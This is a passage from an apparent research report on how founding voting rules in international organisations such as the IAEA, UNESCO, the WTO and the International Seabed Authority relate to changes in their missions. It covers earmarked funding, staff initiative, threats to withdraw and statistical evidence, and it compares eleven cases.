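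The Board has also given itself some freedom over when to report non-compliance. The Statute says that the Board "shall report" it to the Security Council, but after the 2005 finding the Board waited more than four months and took a second vote before reporting Iran. After the 2025 finding it waited fifteen months. The delay leaves time for diplomacy, but it also means that a report the Statute seems to require automatically depends on finding another majority.

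Winning the Board vote led to different results in 2006 and 2026. The voting rule was the same, but the major powers had stopped agreeing with one another. RFE/RL reports that Russia and China abstained in September 2005. They voted to report Iran the following February, and the Security Council later ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions. In 2026 both opposed the report. In *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Murphy (2026) considers concrete action by the Council unlikely because both can veto it.

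Iran can also retaliate by restricting inspections. It responded to the 2022 resolution by expanding enrichment at an underground site. After the November 2025 vote, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed that June (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A year later, the Director General told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The bombing is probably a larger reason for Iran's refusal than the votes, but this is another case of an outvoted state refusing to comply, as in Maggi and Morelli's model.

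### Did the Board keep safeguards central?

The timing suggests that outside events drove most of the changes in the IAEA's mission. Safeguards grew after the NPT, even as developing countries gained seats, and became more intrusive after the discoveries in Iraq. Nuclear security became a major programme after the September 11 attacks.

But the Board also made decisions of its own. The NPT required states to accept safeguards but left the Agency to work out the details, and the Board approved a standard agreement in 1971. After 1991 it could have treated Iraq as a special case and left the rules for other states unchanged. Washington and Moscow both had seats and both wanted stronger inspections, which made it easier for the Board to agree on them. They would probably have worked for the same result under another voting rule, although they might have had to offer more aid in return.

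The budget is the best evidence that the voting rule mattered. If the General Conference could write the budget by simple majority, developing countries would probably have moved technical cooperation into the assessed part long ago. The main contributors could prevent this because the Board controls the draft and the budget needs a two-thirds vote. Safeguards might not have shrunk under a simple majority, since developing countries could have voted to increase funding for both and charged rich countries more.

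A body that verifies compliance does not need reserved seats, either. The OPCW's members, who have equal votes, widened its investigators' powers in 2018. The OPCW and the IAEA both have a treaty that obliges states to accept inspections. Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected very little, even though designated members held most of the seats on its Board.

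## Changing a mission without winning a vote: earmarked money, staff initiative and exit

The IAEA's Board approved a programme on nuclear security, but a few rich governments paid for most of it and so had a large say in its scope. A body's work can change under any voting rule, because donors can pay for the activities they prefer, staff can start something new and ask for approval later, and members can leave, or refuse to join, until the others offer better terms.

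### Money with conditions

Suppose the cable body collects $40 million a year in dues, and its members vote to spend $10 million on standards and $30 million on training. A rich founder then gives $8 million that the body may spend only on standards. The other members can keep spending on standards at $10 million by moving $8 million of dues to training. But if the founder gives $60 million, standards will get at least 60 percent of the total even if the members vote to spend all the dues on training.

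*How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham 2024) describes how control over UN spending shifted from the members collectively to individual donors. With mandatory dues, the members decide together what each state pays and what the money is for. With voluntary gifts to a common fund, each donor decides how much to give, but the members still decide how to spend it. With earmarked gifts, the donor decides both. Donors to a common fund can exercise control only collectively, which dilutes the influence of each (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya 2023).

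The UN paid for its early development work, the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance and the Special Fund, with voluntary contributions to common funds. The rules of both programmes prohibited earmarking. Governments started to relax this prohibition in the 1960s because countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden were offering contributions for specific purposes. These donors were not trying to take control from the UN's governing bodies. In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham argues that the states with a reason to allow earmarking were those that were friendly to the UN and wanted it to do more.

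In the 1980s Western governments adopted a policy of zero growth in their dues to UN budgets. Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) attributes this partly to the developing countries' majority in the General Assembly, which was also the background to the 1986 budget compromise. Earmarked money grew steadily from the 1990s while other funding levelled off. Donors had first used the relaxed rules to add to the common funds but now used them to replace those funds. About forty years after the first rule changes, earmarked gifts were the dominant form of voluntary funding, though no assembly had voted for that result.

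According to Graham, donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN system's $60 billion in 2021, and nearly 80 percent of the money for its development and humanitarian bodies. The latest shares are about the same. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* puts the development and humanitarian share at roughly 81 percent in 2023. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times*, which summarises the 2025 edition of the main annual report on UN finance, reports that three of every five dollars spent across the whole system were earmarked. Dues make up only 27 percent of income, according to Global Observatory.

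In 2018 governments tried to reverse the trend toward earmarking by adopting a Funding Compact. Donors were to give more unearmarked money and UN agencies were to become more efficient and open, but the unearmarked share of voluntary funding has fallen since. Recent aid cuts have not obviously returned control to the assemblies either. OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* reports that contributions to the UN's development bodies fell by 9.8 percent in 2024, to $40.2 billion, and that unearmarked and earmarked money both shrank.

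A donor doesn't need to be a state. The Gates Foundation has no vote in the World Health Organization (WHO), but it has been one of the organisation's largest contributors for years, and much of its money has gone to fighting polio. In the late 2010s polio took up around a fifth of the WHO's budget, far more than polio's share of the world's disease. Daugirdas (2021) points out in *Funding Global Governance* that few formal rules limit what a donor can ask for. Assemblies can and do still vote for new tasks, but *Financing the United Nations*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes a widening gap between what members ask the UN to do and what it can pay for. A task that members vote for but nobody funds is a case of neglect, in the sense used earlier.

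The earmarked share probably overstates how far donors have taken over. Humanitarian work accounts for 45 percent of UN spending, and a government that reserves money for famine relief in one country may be answering an appeal that UN staff wrote. Donors also wouldn't give some of the money without conditions. Graham expects any return to common funding to reduce the total, so the realistic alternative to a donor-led UN may be a smaller UN.

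The founding voting rule may have caused some of this. Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, argue that rich states treat earmarks as a substitute for weighted votes. Among the climate funds they compare, those attached to development banks use weighted voting, while in the UN system, where equal votes are the norm, rich states pressed for rules that let them earmark. If they are right, equal voting affected the mission by encouraging donors to go around the vote. But weighted voting doesn't always replace separate funding. The IMF has weighted votes, and its members still put the money for its long-term climate loans in a separate voluntary trust.

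### What staff can do between votes

Political scientists often describe an organisation's members as a principal, who delegates a task, and its staff as an agent, who carries it out. The members delegate because they lack the time or the expertise. The staff know more about the work than the members do, and may want different things, such as a bigger budget or a more interesting subject. If the staff stray too far from what the members want, the members can cut the money, replace the head of the organisation or rewrite the mandate. But the voting rule determines how many members must agree before they can act.

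As the cable body showed, a high threshold makes it harder for members to reverse what staff have started, as long as the money continues. The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet has studied how staff get members to go along in the first place. *Expert Knowledge as a Strategic Resource* (2017) examines how staff at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, came to shape international standards on bioethics, a field at the edge of their mandate to which the WHO had at least as good a claim.

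In 1993 UNESCO's Director-General, the biochemist Federico Mayor, set up an International Bioethics Committee of outside experts. The committee drafted a declaration on the human genome, which UNESCO's members adopted in 1997 and the UN General Assembly endorsed the next year. UNESCO then had a declaration to oversee, and it made the committee permanent, with 36 experts whom the Director-General appoints. In 2001 the members asked for a study of whether a general declaration on bioethics was possible. The committee reported in 2003 that it was, the members told the Director-General to prepare one, and the committee wrote the first draft.

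Littoz-Monnet argues that the experts helped the staff because their reputation made UNESCO look like a natural home for the subject and their reports made a political choice look like a technical one. Since the secretariat selected the experts and organised their work, it could also influence what they recommended. By the time governments voted, they were choosing between a finished draft and nothing. UNESCO later used much the same sequence for AI, with a preliminary study in 2019, a group of 24 experts appointed by the Director-General in 2020, and a recommendation adopted by the members in 2021.

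Governments also influenced both declarations, however. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, nine months before the genome declaration, and many governments wanted an international statement against cloning people. In 2005 government negotiators rewrote parts of the committee's draft before the members adopted the general declaration. Neither declaration is binding, and members might have resisted a treaty much harder. The staff seem to have decided that UNESCO, rather than the WHO, would do the work, and to have made it happen sooner. It is less clear that the staff got governments to accept anything those governments didn't want.

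A general difficulty with the principal-agent argument is that staff who know what members will tolerate propose only that, so a secretariat that gets everything it asks for may be powerful or merely careful. The argument also works best with a single principal. In practice, some members may encourage staff to do what others oppose, as the American government did when it pressed IMF management to cut back the Fund's climate work.

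Two other works suggest further limits. *Follow the Money*, which examines the secretariats of the UN's environmental treaties, points out that members can take back or redirect what they have given, though only at the next annual or biennial meeting. *Member-dominated international organizations as actors* (2022) argues that an organisation can act as more than the sum of its members even when the members prepare and adopt every decision themselves. On that view, a change of mission that no single government planned doesn't prove that the staff caused it.

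### Leaving and threatening to leave

A government that can't win a vote can threaten to leave. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail and gives each of its 192 members one vote. The union's rates made it cheap to send small parcels from China to America. The other members did not want to run a world postal system without the United States, and in September 2019 they agreed to let countries with heavy incoming mail set more of their own rates. The United States then cancelled its notice.

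*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) estimates that governments don't carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave international organisations. Its data contain 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* adds that these withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations, 17 percent of the total. About half of the states that left later returned.

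*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) uses another count, of 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, to test whether states are more likely to leave organisations that have more power over them. The chance that a member would leave a particular organisation in a given year was a little over one in a thousand. It more than doubled where a majority could take binding decisions. It was almost four times as high where members had delegated the most to staff and other independent organs as where they had delegated nothing. Both effects were stronger for democracies.

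Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas disagree. They tested in several ways for a link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals, and found no systematic one. They think a state leaves mainly because its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or because its power is declining and it expects less influence later.

The two pairs may disagree partly because they measured different things. An overall score for authority can hide the effect of the voting rule. The finding on delegation looks weaker than the one on majority voting, because in a separate paper Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler conclude that delegated authority keeps members from leaving, while majority voting still leads them to leave. Exit clauses might also explain some of the effect of majority voting. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports them in 57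 percent of equal-vote majority bodies and 41 percent of those that need unanimity. But the result held when Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild accounted for exit clauses in one of their checks. Both pairs agree that states with unusual preferences leave more often. In the cable body, likewise, the founders at 1 and 2 have the most reason to leave once a majority has moved the mission to 5.

An organisation usually survives the loss of a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that single exits have no general effect on survival, but that survival becomes less likely as the share of members leaving rises. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the organisation may be more likely to last, because the remaining members reform it to bring that state back.

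One departure can also lead to others. Britain left UNIDO, the UN's industrial development body, in 2012, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count eight more countries that had followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. UNIDO's members still had equal votes, but fewer of its main contributors remained.

### The United States and UNESCO

The United States has left UNESCO twice, and its third withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. It first gave notice in 1983 and left at the end of 1984. The Reagan administration complained about mismanagement, a growing budget and political bias. It particularly disliked the New World Information and Communication Order, a campaign by developing countries for a fairer flow of news, which Western governments and newspapers saw as an excuse for state control of the press. Britain left a year after the United States, after a majority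 had rejected its proposals for reform. Together, the two countries had paid almost 30 percent of UNESCO's dues.

UNESCO retreated from the campaign. Mayor became Director-General in 1987, and in 1989 the members adopted a communication strategy that emphasised press freedom. The outvoted states got much of what they wanted after they had given up their votes, though the United States didn't return until 2003. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention the reasons the United States cited for returning, which were budget cuts and changes in hiring, but also its wish for allies at the time of the Iraq war.

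In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American laws from the 1990s prohibit payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States immediately stopped paying its dues, which made up 22 percent of the total. Members knew about the laws before they voted, and the majority accepted the loss and never reversed the decision. The first Trump administration withdrew the United States from UNESCO at the end of 2018, citing unpaid dues, the need for reform and bias against Israel. The country rejoined in 2023 under President Biden, partly because he did not want China to have more influence over UNESCO's standards.

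In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. Its objections were more about UNESCO's mission than its management. It cited Palestine's membership, what it called divisive social and cultural causes, and UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

By then the administration had also given notice that it would leave the WHO, which it did in January 2026. In his order, President Trump blamed the organisation for its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to reform and its openness to political influence from its members. He also complained that China paid far less than the United States. In May 2025, during the notice period, the remaining members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that they could have agreed on it if the United States had still been taking part. If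 they are right, the exit moved the WHO further from American preferences, as happens in the cable body when the founders who want a narrow mission leave.

A January 2026 memorandum then listed 66 bodies that the United States would leave or stop funding, about half of them in the UN system, including the UN climate convention, UNCTAD and UN Women. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the institutions as redundant, badly run or captured by people with agendas contrary to America's. The list is less drastic than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the other listed bodies, including the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot withdraw from them.

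Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also note that the United States is staying in the bodies where it has the most formal power. It kept its veto in the Security Council and the largest share of votes at the World Bank. But voting power can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also stayed in the ITU, where it has one vote like every other member and an American runs the secretariat.

### How outsiders rewrote the seabed rules

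States can also exert influence by threatening not to join. The International Seabed Authority has its unusual voting rules because industrial states refused to accept the original ones.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention provided for an Authority that would license mining there and share the benefits. Each member had one vote in the Authority's Assembly, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. A 36-member Council would do most of the detailed work. Half of its seats represented particular interests, such as countries that invested in seabed mining or exported the metals to be mined, and the other half were allocated to balance the regions. Council members also had one vote each. Depending on the subject, decisions required a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus,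 and no interest group had a veto of its own.

Industrial states disliked much of the mining regime, which limited production, required companies to sell their technology, and obliged members to help finance the Authority's own mining business. The Reagan administration also objected to the amendment clause. A conference would review the system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference could not agree within five years, three quarters of the members could adopt and ratify changes that would bind all members, including the United States, even if the Senate had not approved them.

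The majority won the vote in 1982, but the United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign. Most other industrial states signed without ratifying. Several industrial states passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. In November 1993 Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify, so the convention would take effect a year later. Nearly all sixty were developing countries, which had the voting rule they wanted but almost nobody to pay for the Authority.

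UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar had started informal talks between the two sides in 1990. Concessions had become easier to make by then, because metal prices had fallen, large-scale mining looked decades away, and many developing countries had turned towards markets. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Its title describes it as an agreement to implement the mining part of the convention, but where the two texts conflict, the new one prevails. Most states that had already ratified the convention could accept the agreement by signing it and then staying silent for a year. Any state that now joins the convention must also accept the agreement.

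| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council decisions of substance | Two thirds, three quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus on some subjects; otherwise two thirds, unless most of one chamber objects |
| Budget and finance | Assembly approves a budget that the Council submits | Assembly and Council act on advice from a committee with seats for the five largest contributors |
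| Changing the mining system after a review | Three quarters of members can bind the rest | Clause no longer applies |
| The Authority's own mining business | Members help to finance it | Starts with joint ventures, with no duty to finance it |

The Council now has four chambers. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four members, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form the fourth chamber. If all 36 members vote, it takes 13 to defeat a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, but the chambers allow three investor states to defeat it.

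The change brought in most of the outsiders, with Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joining by 1997. The agreement also reserves a Council seat for the United States, but the Senate has never voted on joining. Governments authorised the change by adopting a new treaty, but states outside the convention had brought it about. The majority was united, yet it gave up its founding rule because the Authority had little to do without members that could mine or pay.

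The 1994 rules also affect the present dispute over whether mining should start at all, because they make it much easier for opponents to delay the regulations for commercial mining than to stop a mine. The Council needs consensus to adopt the regulations, so a single member can hold them up. But once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it.

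In 2021 Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gives the Council of the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its regulations for deep-sea mining. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline. By mid-2025, 37 states wanted a ban, a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage that mining would do.

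In April 2025 President Trump offered companies a way around the Authority by ordering officials to speed up permits for international waters under a 1980 American law, one of several national laws that industrial states had passed while they stayed out of the convention. The Metals Company applied within days. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, objected that nobody may mine the international seabed outside its rules. The United States holds that a state that never joined the convention doesn't need the Authority's permission. That July the Council again failed to finish the regulations, but it asked its technical commission to investigate whether mining contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 American regulators began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together.

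The prospect of American permits may push some governments to finish the regulations before companies leave. It could also make opponents less willing to compromise, since weaker rules would not guarantee that the companies stay.

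## Whether voting rules predict mission change: the statistical evidence and the cases compared

Each history so far has a rival explanation, such as the end of empire for the General Assembly or undersea cables for Intelsat. Comparing dozens of organisations could help separate these causes, and political scientists have built the datasets to do this. The studies below test what makes organisations take on more subjects, pass more decisions or suddenly change their agendas, but none directly tests whether a founding voting rule predicts a later change of mission.

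### What makes a portfolio grow

In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) followed 76 major organisations from 1950 to 2010 and counted how many of 25 policy areas, such as trade, migration or taxation, each one dealt with every year. This count is the nearest thing to a statistical measure of mission, but it is crude, because it stays the same when a body drops one area and takes up another. It also leaves out spending and powers, so the OPCW's new authority to name those responsible for chemical attacks would not change it.

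They expected community and the founding treaty to matter. Community means how alike the members are in religion, culture, geography, political system and legal tradition. Some treaties specify fairly exactly what the organisation may do, while others set a broad aim and leave the tasks for later.

Their regressions compare each organisation with itself in earlier years. Community and treaty type change little from year to year, so they multiplied each by the organisation's age. They found that bodies with similar members add policy areas faster than others, as do bodies with open-ended treaties. The *Online appendix for “A Theory of International Organization”* (2019) gives a coefficient of 0.111 for treaty type, or roughly one extra policy area every nine years for a body with an open-ended treaty. The separate effect of community is smaller, but similar states are also much more likely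 to sign open-ended treaties. Together with the control variables, community and treaty type account for about half the variation in portfolios over time.

This fits the OECD and the ITU, whose broadly worded purposes made new work easy to accept. It also points to another possible explanation in the charter besides the voting rule, since a loosely worded article on purposes may let a mission grow whatever the voting clause requires. The UN is an exception to the link between community and open-ended treaties. Its members have so little in common that the model gives it, on average, only a 13 percent chance of having an open-ended treaty, but it has one.

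The data on 76 organisations offer only weak support for the idea that new members change an organisation's mission, as they did in the example of the cable body. In the main model, a larger membership does not reliably predict a larger portfolio. An alternative model that treats the portfolio as a count does find an effect, as does a test on 34 trade organisations. However, the trade result disappears without the European Union, which grew from six members to 28 and from four policy areas to 24. Domination by a single powerful state also makes no reliable difference across the full sample.

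These results don't refute the cable body model, because it predicts that newcomers matter only where they have enough votes to change the mission. Testing that prediction would require combining membership growth with the voting rule, which none of the statistical models does. Hooghe and colleagues tried to explain the voting rule itself but did not test it as a cause of portfolio growth.

### Putting a number on a voting rule

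Researchers in this field use "pooling" for how far states give up their individual vetoes by deciding jointly. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, explain how they score it. For a given kind of decision, the score is

$$p = v \times b \times r$$

Here $v$ is 0 if each state decides for itself, 0.33 under unanimity or consensus, 0.66 under a supermajority and 1 under a simple majority. The weight $b$ is below 1 if the decision is not fully binding, and $r$ is below 1 if states must ratify it. The overall score is the average across six kinds of decision: policy, the budget, amending the charter, admitting members, suspending members and dealing with members that don't pay. A separate delegation score measures how far independent staff, courts and other non-state bodies take part in decisions and disputes.

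If a simple majority can adopt a rule that is only conditionally binding ($b = 0.75$) and applies only to states that ratify it ($r = 0.5$), the score is 0.375, slightly more than the 0.33 for a binding decision that needs unanimity. This makes sense as a measure of lost sovereignty, because an outvoted state can stay out, as many did after the ITU's Dubai conference. But a low score can therefore reflect either a strict voting rule or weak powers.

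The scale also leaves out who can block a decision. It counts both a two-thirds majority of equal states and an 85 percent majority of weighted votes as supermajorities, although at the IMF one member can block an 85 percent vote alone. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) found that the IMF and the World Bank had the most pooling of the 72 organisations they compared. A study that used this score to predict mission change would therefore treat the IMF as a body where states have largely given up their vetoes.

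### Do broader bodies keep their vetoes?

Hooghe and Marks looked at the 72 organisations as they stood in 2010 and found that those with broader remits pooled less authority. A body with a single task typically departed from unanimity in three or four of the six kinds of decision, and a body with 20 policy areas in only one. For example, the Universal Postal Union adopts budgets and policies by simple majority, while the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which has a broad remit, decides everything by consensus. They argue that governments keep their vetoes in broad organisations because these are more likely to make a decision that hurts a government at home.

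In this sample, organisations that require unanimity tend to have the broadest portfolios, which counts against a simple version of the claim that vetoes freeze missions. But many of these organisations are small regional clubs whose founders may have given them broad missions from the start, and data from 2010 alone can't show what they added later. The data also leave out Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

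The negative link is not very robust either. It weakens when Hooghe and Marks drop weighted voting from the model. In the later data on 76 organisations, breadth does not reliably predict how much pooling the founders chose. Hooghe and colleagues found that the link reverses over time, with an organisation's pooling score tending to rise by about 0.01 for each policy area it adds. Both patterns could hold if small regional organisations start broad and keep their vetoes, while any organisation that takes on more work finds vetoes a greater hindrance and gives some of them up. In that case, the mission and the voting rule affect each other.

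### More decisions and sudden changes of agenda

Two related studies count decisions instead of policy areas. *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, a conference paper by Sommerer and Tallberg (2016), examined the yearly output of 20 organisations from 1980 to 2015. Bodies with more members, or with more divided members, adopted fewer decisions. The voting rule had no clear effect by itself, but divisions reduced output more where decisions needed unanimity, and a large membership reduced it more under majority voting. The second result is harder to explain, because majority voting is supposed to make large groups manageable.

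The two researchers later worked with two colleagues to extend the study to 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011, in *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021). They compared each body's output with its own past, because the European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. Here pooling did have an effect of its own. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of pooling raised long-run output by 0.14 on an index where 1 means that a body matches its past average. Pooling had no reliable effect on short-run output.

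Even the long-run effect of pooling seems to depend on how much access outside groups, such as companies and charities, have. When Sommerer and colleagues let the effect vary with access, it was close to zero in bodies that gave these groups none. Greater access was associated with higher output where pooling was high and with lower output where it was low. The number of members and the divisions among them, which mattered in the conference paper, no longer had a reliable effect, possibly because the outcome is now growth in output instead of the number of decisions.

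These results are only indirect evidence about mission change, because a body can adopt twice as many decisions without changing its mission. They do support one step of the argument, that majority voting makes decisions of any kind easier to reach. For the UN, the 2021 study counts decisions by the Security Council but not the General Assembly, so it can't test the equal-vote case described earlier.

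Agendas are a closer measure of mission. In *Stability and change in international policy-making*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) collected 18,523 decisions that five bodies adopted between 1980 and 2015: the UN General Assembly, the European Union, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. They used keywords to sort the decisions into 16 topics and measured how much attention each topic gained or lost from year to year. In all five bodies, attention to most topics hardly changed in most years, while attention to a few changed much more than a bell curve would predict.

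They expected more such jumps where decisions are harder to reach, and found them. The published version, Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017), reports the same pattern within organisations over time. This resembles the cable body under a two-thirds rule, where the mission changed only when the fourth newcomer arrived. But the study's measure of difficulty combines the voting rule with the number of members and how divided those members are, so it is unclear how much the rule itself contributes. Five organisations would also be too few to separate three causes that tend to occur together.

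Formal rules may also explain less than daily practice. The political scientist Ranjit Lall found in 2017 that organisations performed better when their staff were independent of governments in practice, but that independence written into their charters was not associated with better performance. He argues that governments use organisations for their own purposes and that formal protections often fail to stop them. The IMF's rules, for example, did not stop American pressure over climate work in 2025. Lall measured how well organisations do their jobs, and Sommerer and colleagues point out that this differs from their own measure of performance. His result doesn't show whether independent staff would use their freedom to protect the founding mission or to abandon it.

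### Founders choose the rule

Founders don't choose voting rules at random. Taking the 266 organisations in Blake and Payton's data from 2004 and comparing how many with each voting rule had changed their missions could therefore be badly misleading.

Suppose there are 100 bodies that set technical standards and 100 that deal with defence. Founders give majority voting to 80 of the technical bodies but only 20 of the defence bodies, and the rest require unanimity. Over fifty years, 60 percent of the technical bodies and 20 percent of the defence bodies broaden their missions, whatever their voting rule. So 52 of the 100 bodies with majority voting broaden their missions, compared with 28 of the 100 that require unanimity. Majority voting seems to nearly double the chance of a broader mission, although it has no effect in this example.

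Real founders seem to choose this way. In Hooghe and colleagues' data, organisations that deal with matters such as defence, policing, money or taxation started with pooling scores about 0.07 lower than otherwise similar bodies. OTIF, the body for international rail transport, is at the other extreme and decides most matters by simple majority. Hooghe and Marks explain that states lose little by being outvoted on rail standards but a lot by having none.

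The number of members an organisation had in 2010 is a better guide to its original voting rule than the number it had at its founding. The founders apparently foresaw how large it would become and gave up vetoes that would have been unworkable. This complicates the account of the cable body, in which majority voting lets newcomers change the mission. If founders choose majority voting because they expect newcomers, the expected growth could explain both the rule and the later mission.

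Other explanations for the choice of voting rule have weaker support. Hooghe and colleagues found no link between similar interests and majority voting once they controlled for the number of members, although Maggi and Morelli's model implies that groups with similar interests should find majority voting easier to adopt. It is also unclear whether technical experts are more willing to be outvoted. Fifteen of the 76 bodies, including the ITU, require some state representatives to have expert qualifications. These bodies do pool more authority, but nearly all of them have worldwide membership, which explains the difference just as well.

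The causes of an organisation's design may also vary with its type. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members is related to design only in general-purpose bodies. Researchers who pool these with single-task bodies could therefore adjust for the wrong variables.

Rules also change after the founding. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus, which she interprets as a move towards less open decision-making. Data on the rules in force in 2004 or 2010 may therefore include a rule that members adopted because their work had already changed.

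Comparing each organisation with its own past removes many of these differences, but it also removes the founding rule, which by definition stays the same. The way around this is the one that Hooghe and colleagues used for community and treaty type:

$$S_{it} = a_i + \beta\,(F_i \times A_{it}) + \text{controls}$$

Here $S_{it}$ is the number of policy areas that organisation $i$ has in year $t$, $a_i$ is its fixed starting point, $F_i$ is its founding pooling score and $A_{it}$ is its age. A positive $\beta$ would mean that bodies that began with more majority voting add policy areas faster. The data for this test already exist. A positive result might not mean that the voting rules caused the growth, because founders who expected a broad mission may have chosen rules to suit it.

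Hooghe and colleagues point out that, in a long historical view, all their organisations belong to a single case, the liberal order after the Second World War. No model can remove this limit, and the observed patterns may have depended on American power and the absence of another world war.

### The cases compared

The table compares the cable body model's predictions with eleven histories. A hit means the main change, or the lack of one, matched the prediction based on the founding rule. "Partial" means an important part of the history fits the prediction and another part doesn't.

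| Body | Founding rule | Predicted change | Observed change | Strongest rival cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Equal votes; majority or two thirds | Programme follows the newer majority | More work on decolonisation and development | End of empire, which also changed older members' views | Hit |
| ITU | Equal votes, but every government had to approve revisions | Only what every government accepts | Telephone and radio by agreement; aid, internet policy and AI after the rule changed | New technology | Partial |
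| IMF | Votes weighted mainly by quota; 80 percent for major changes | Follows large shareholders; United States can block but not move it alone | Crisis lending; climate work that shrank under American pressure without a vote | Currency crises and informal influence | Partial |
| Intelsat | Votes weighted by investment | Follows the largest users | Became a private company | Cables and private satellites | Partial |
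| IAEA | Board with most seats reserved | Follows advanced nuclear states | Inspections grew, mostly after elected members gained a majority | NPT and the discoveries in Iraq | Partial |
| GATT and WTO | Equal votes, seldom used | Follows the developing-country majority | Added services and intellectual property, as rich members wanted | Threat to leave GATT | Miss |
| COPUOS | Consensus | No new work that one member opposes | Same subject, but no treaty since 1979 | Space powers lost interest in binding rules | Hit |
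| Conference on Disarmament | Consensus on everything | Deadlock, with new work going elsewhere | No treaty since 1996; nuclear weapons ban negotiated elsewhere | Nuclear powers did not want to negotiate | Hit |
| OPCW | Consensus, then two thirds | New powers if two thirds of those voting agree | Gained the power to name attackers | Attacks in Syria and Salisbury | Hit |
| OECD | Unanimity, with a right to abstain | Little change; new work paid for separately | Much wider work, some of it in separate programmes | Broad purposes and similar members | Partial |
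| International Seabed Authority | Equal votes; mostly two thirds or three quarters | Mining rules suit the developing-country majority | New treaty rewrote the rules to suit industrial states | Refusal to join | Miss |

The rule's predictions were correct in four of the eleven cases, partly correct in five and wrong in two. Counting the partly correct predictions as successes raises the total from four to nine. Two of the four fully correct predictions, for COPUOS and the Conference on Disarmament, were that little would happen, which is the easiest kind of prediction to get right.

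Some results also depend on whether the founding rule or a later one is counted. The IAEA's history fits its founding Board better than the Board it has had since 1973, while the ITU's history fits its later majority rule better than its founding rule.

A simpler theory, that a mission follows the states whose participation the organisation cannot replace, does about as well. It fits the IMF, the IAEA, the WTO, the Seabed Authority and the two consensus forums, as well as the ITU's failure to gain control of domain names. It fits poorly at the General Assembly, where the majority set up offices that the richest states had not asked for, and at the OPCW, where Russia lost. In both cases the majority could act through the organisation's own staff and budget. Where the majority needed outvoted states to open their markets, pay for a mining authority or change their networks, winning the vote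 achieved much less. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from the same eleven cases and needs testing on others.

The WTO and the Seabed Authority are enough to reject the claim that the founding rule always decides the mission, but the eleven cases can't show how much difference the rule usually makes. They are well-documented bodies with eventful histories rather than a random sample, and organisations that quietly did the same job for a century are missing. With five or six possible causes and only eleven outcomes, several explanations will fit by chance.

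The best evidence in these histories comes from two disputes in which similar demands were considered under two different voting rules. One was over South Africa's place in the UN, and the other was over naming those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Both times, a veto in the Security Council blocked action and a vote in another body allowed it. The selection problem is smaller here because nobody had chosen either rule with that dispute in mind. But each dispute concerned a single decision, so they are better evidence that a veto can stop a change than that a founding rule determines a body's mission fifty years later.

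## Voting rules in existing and proposed AI institutions

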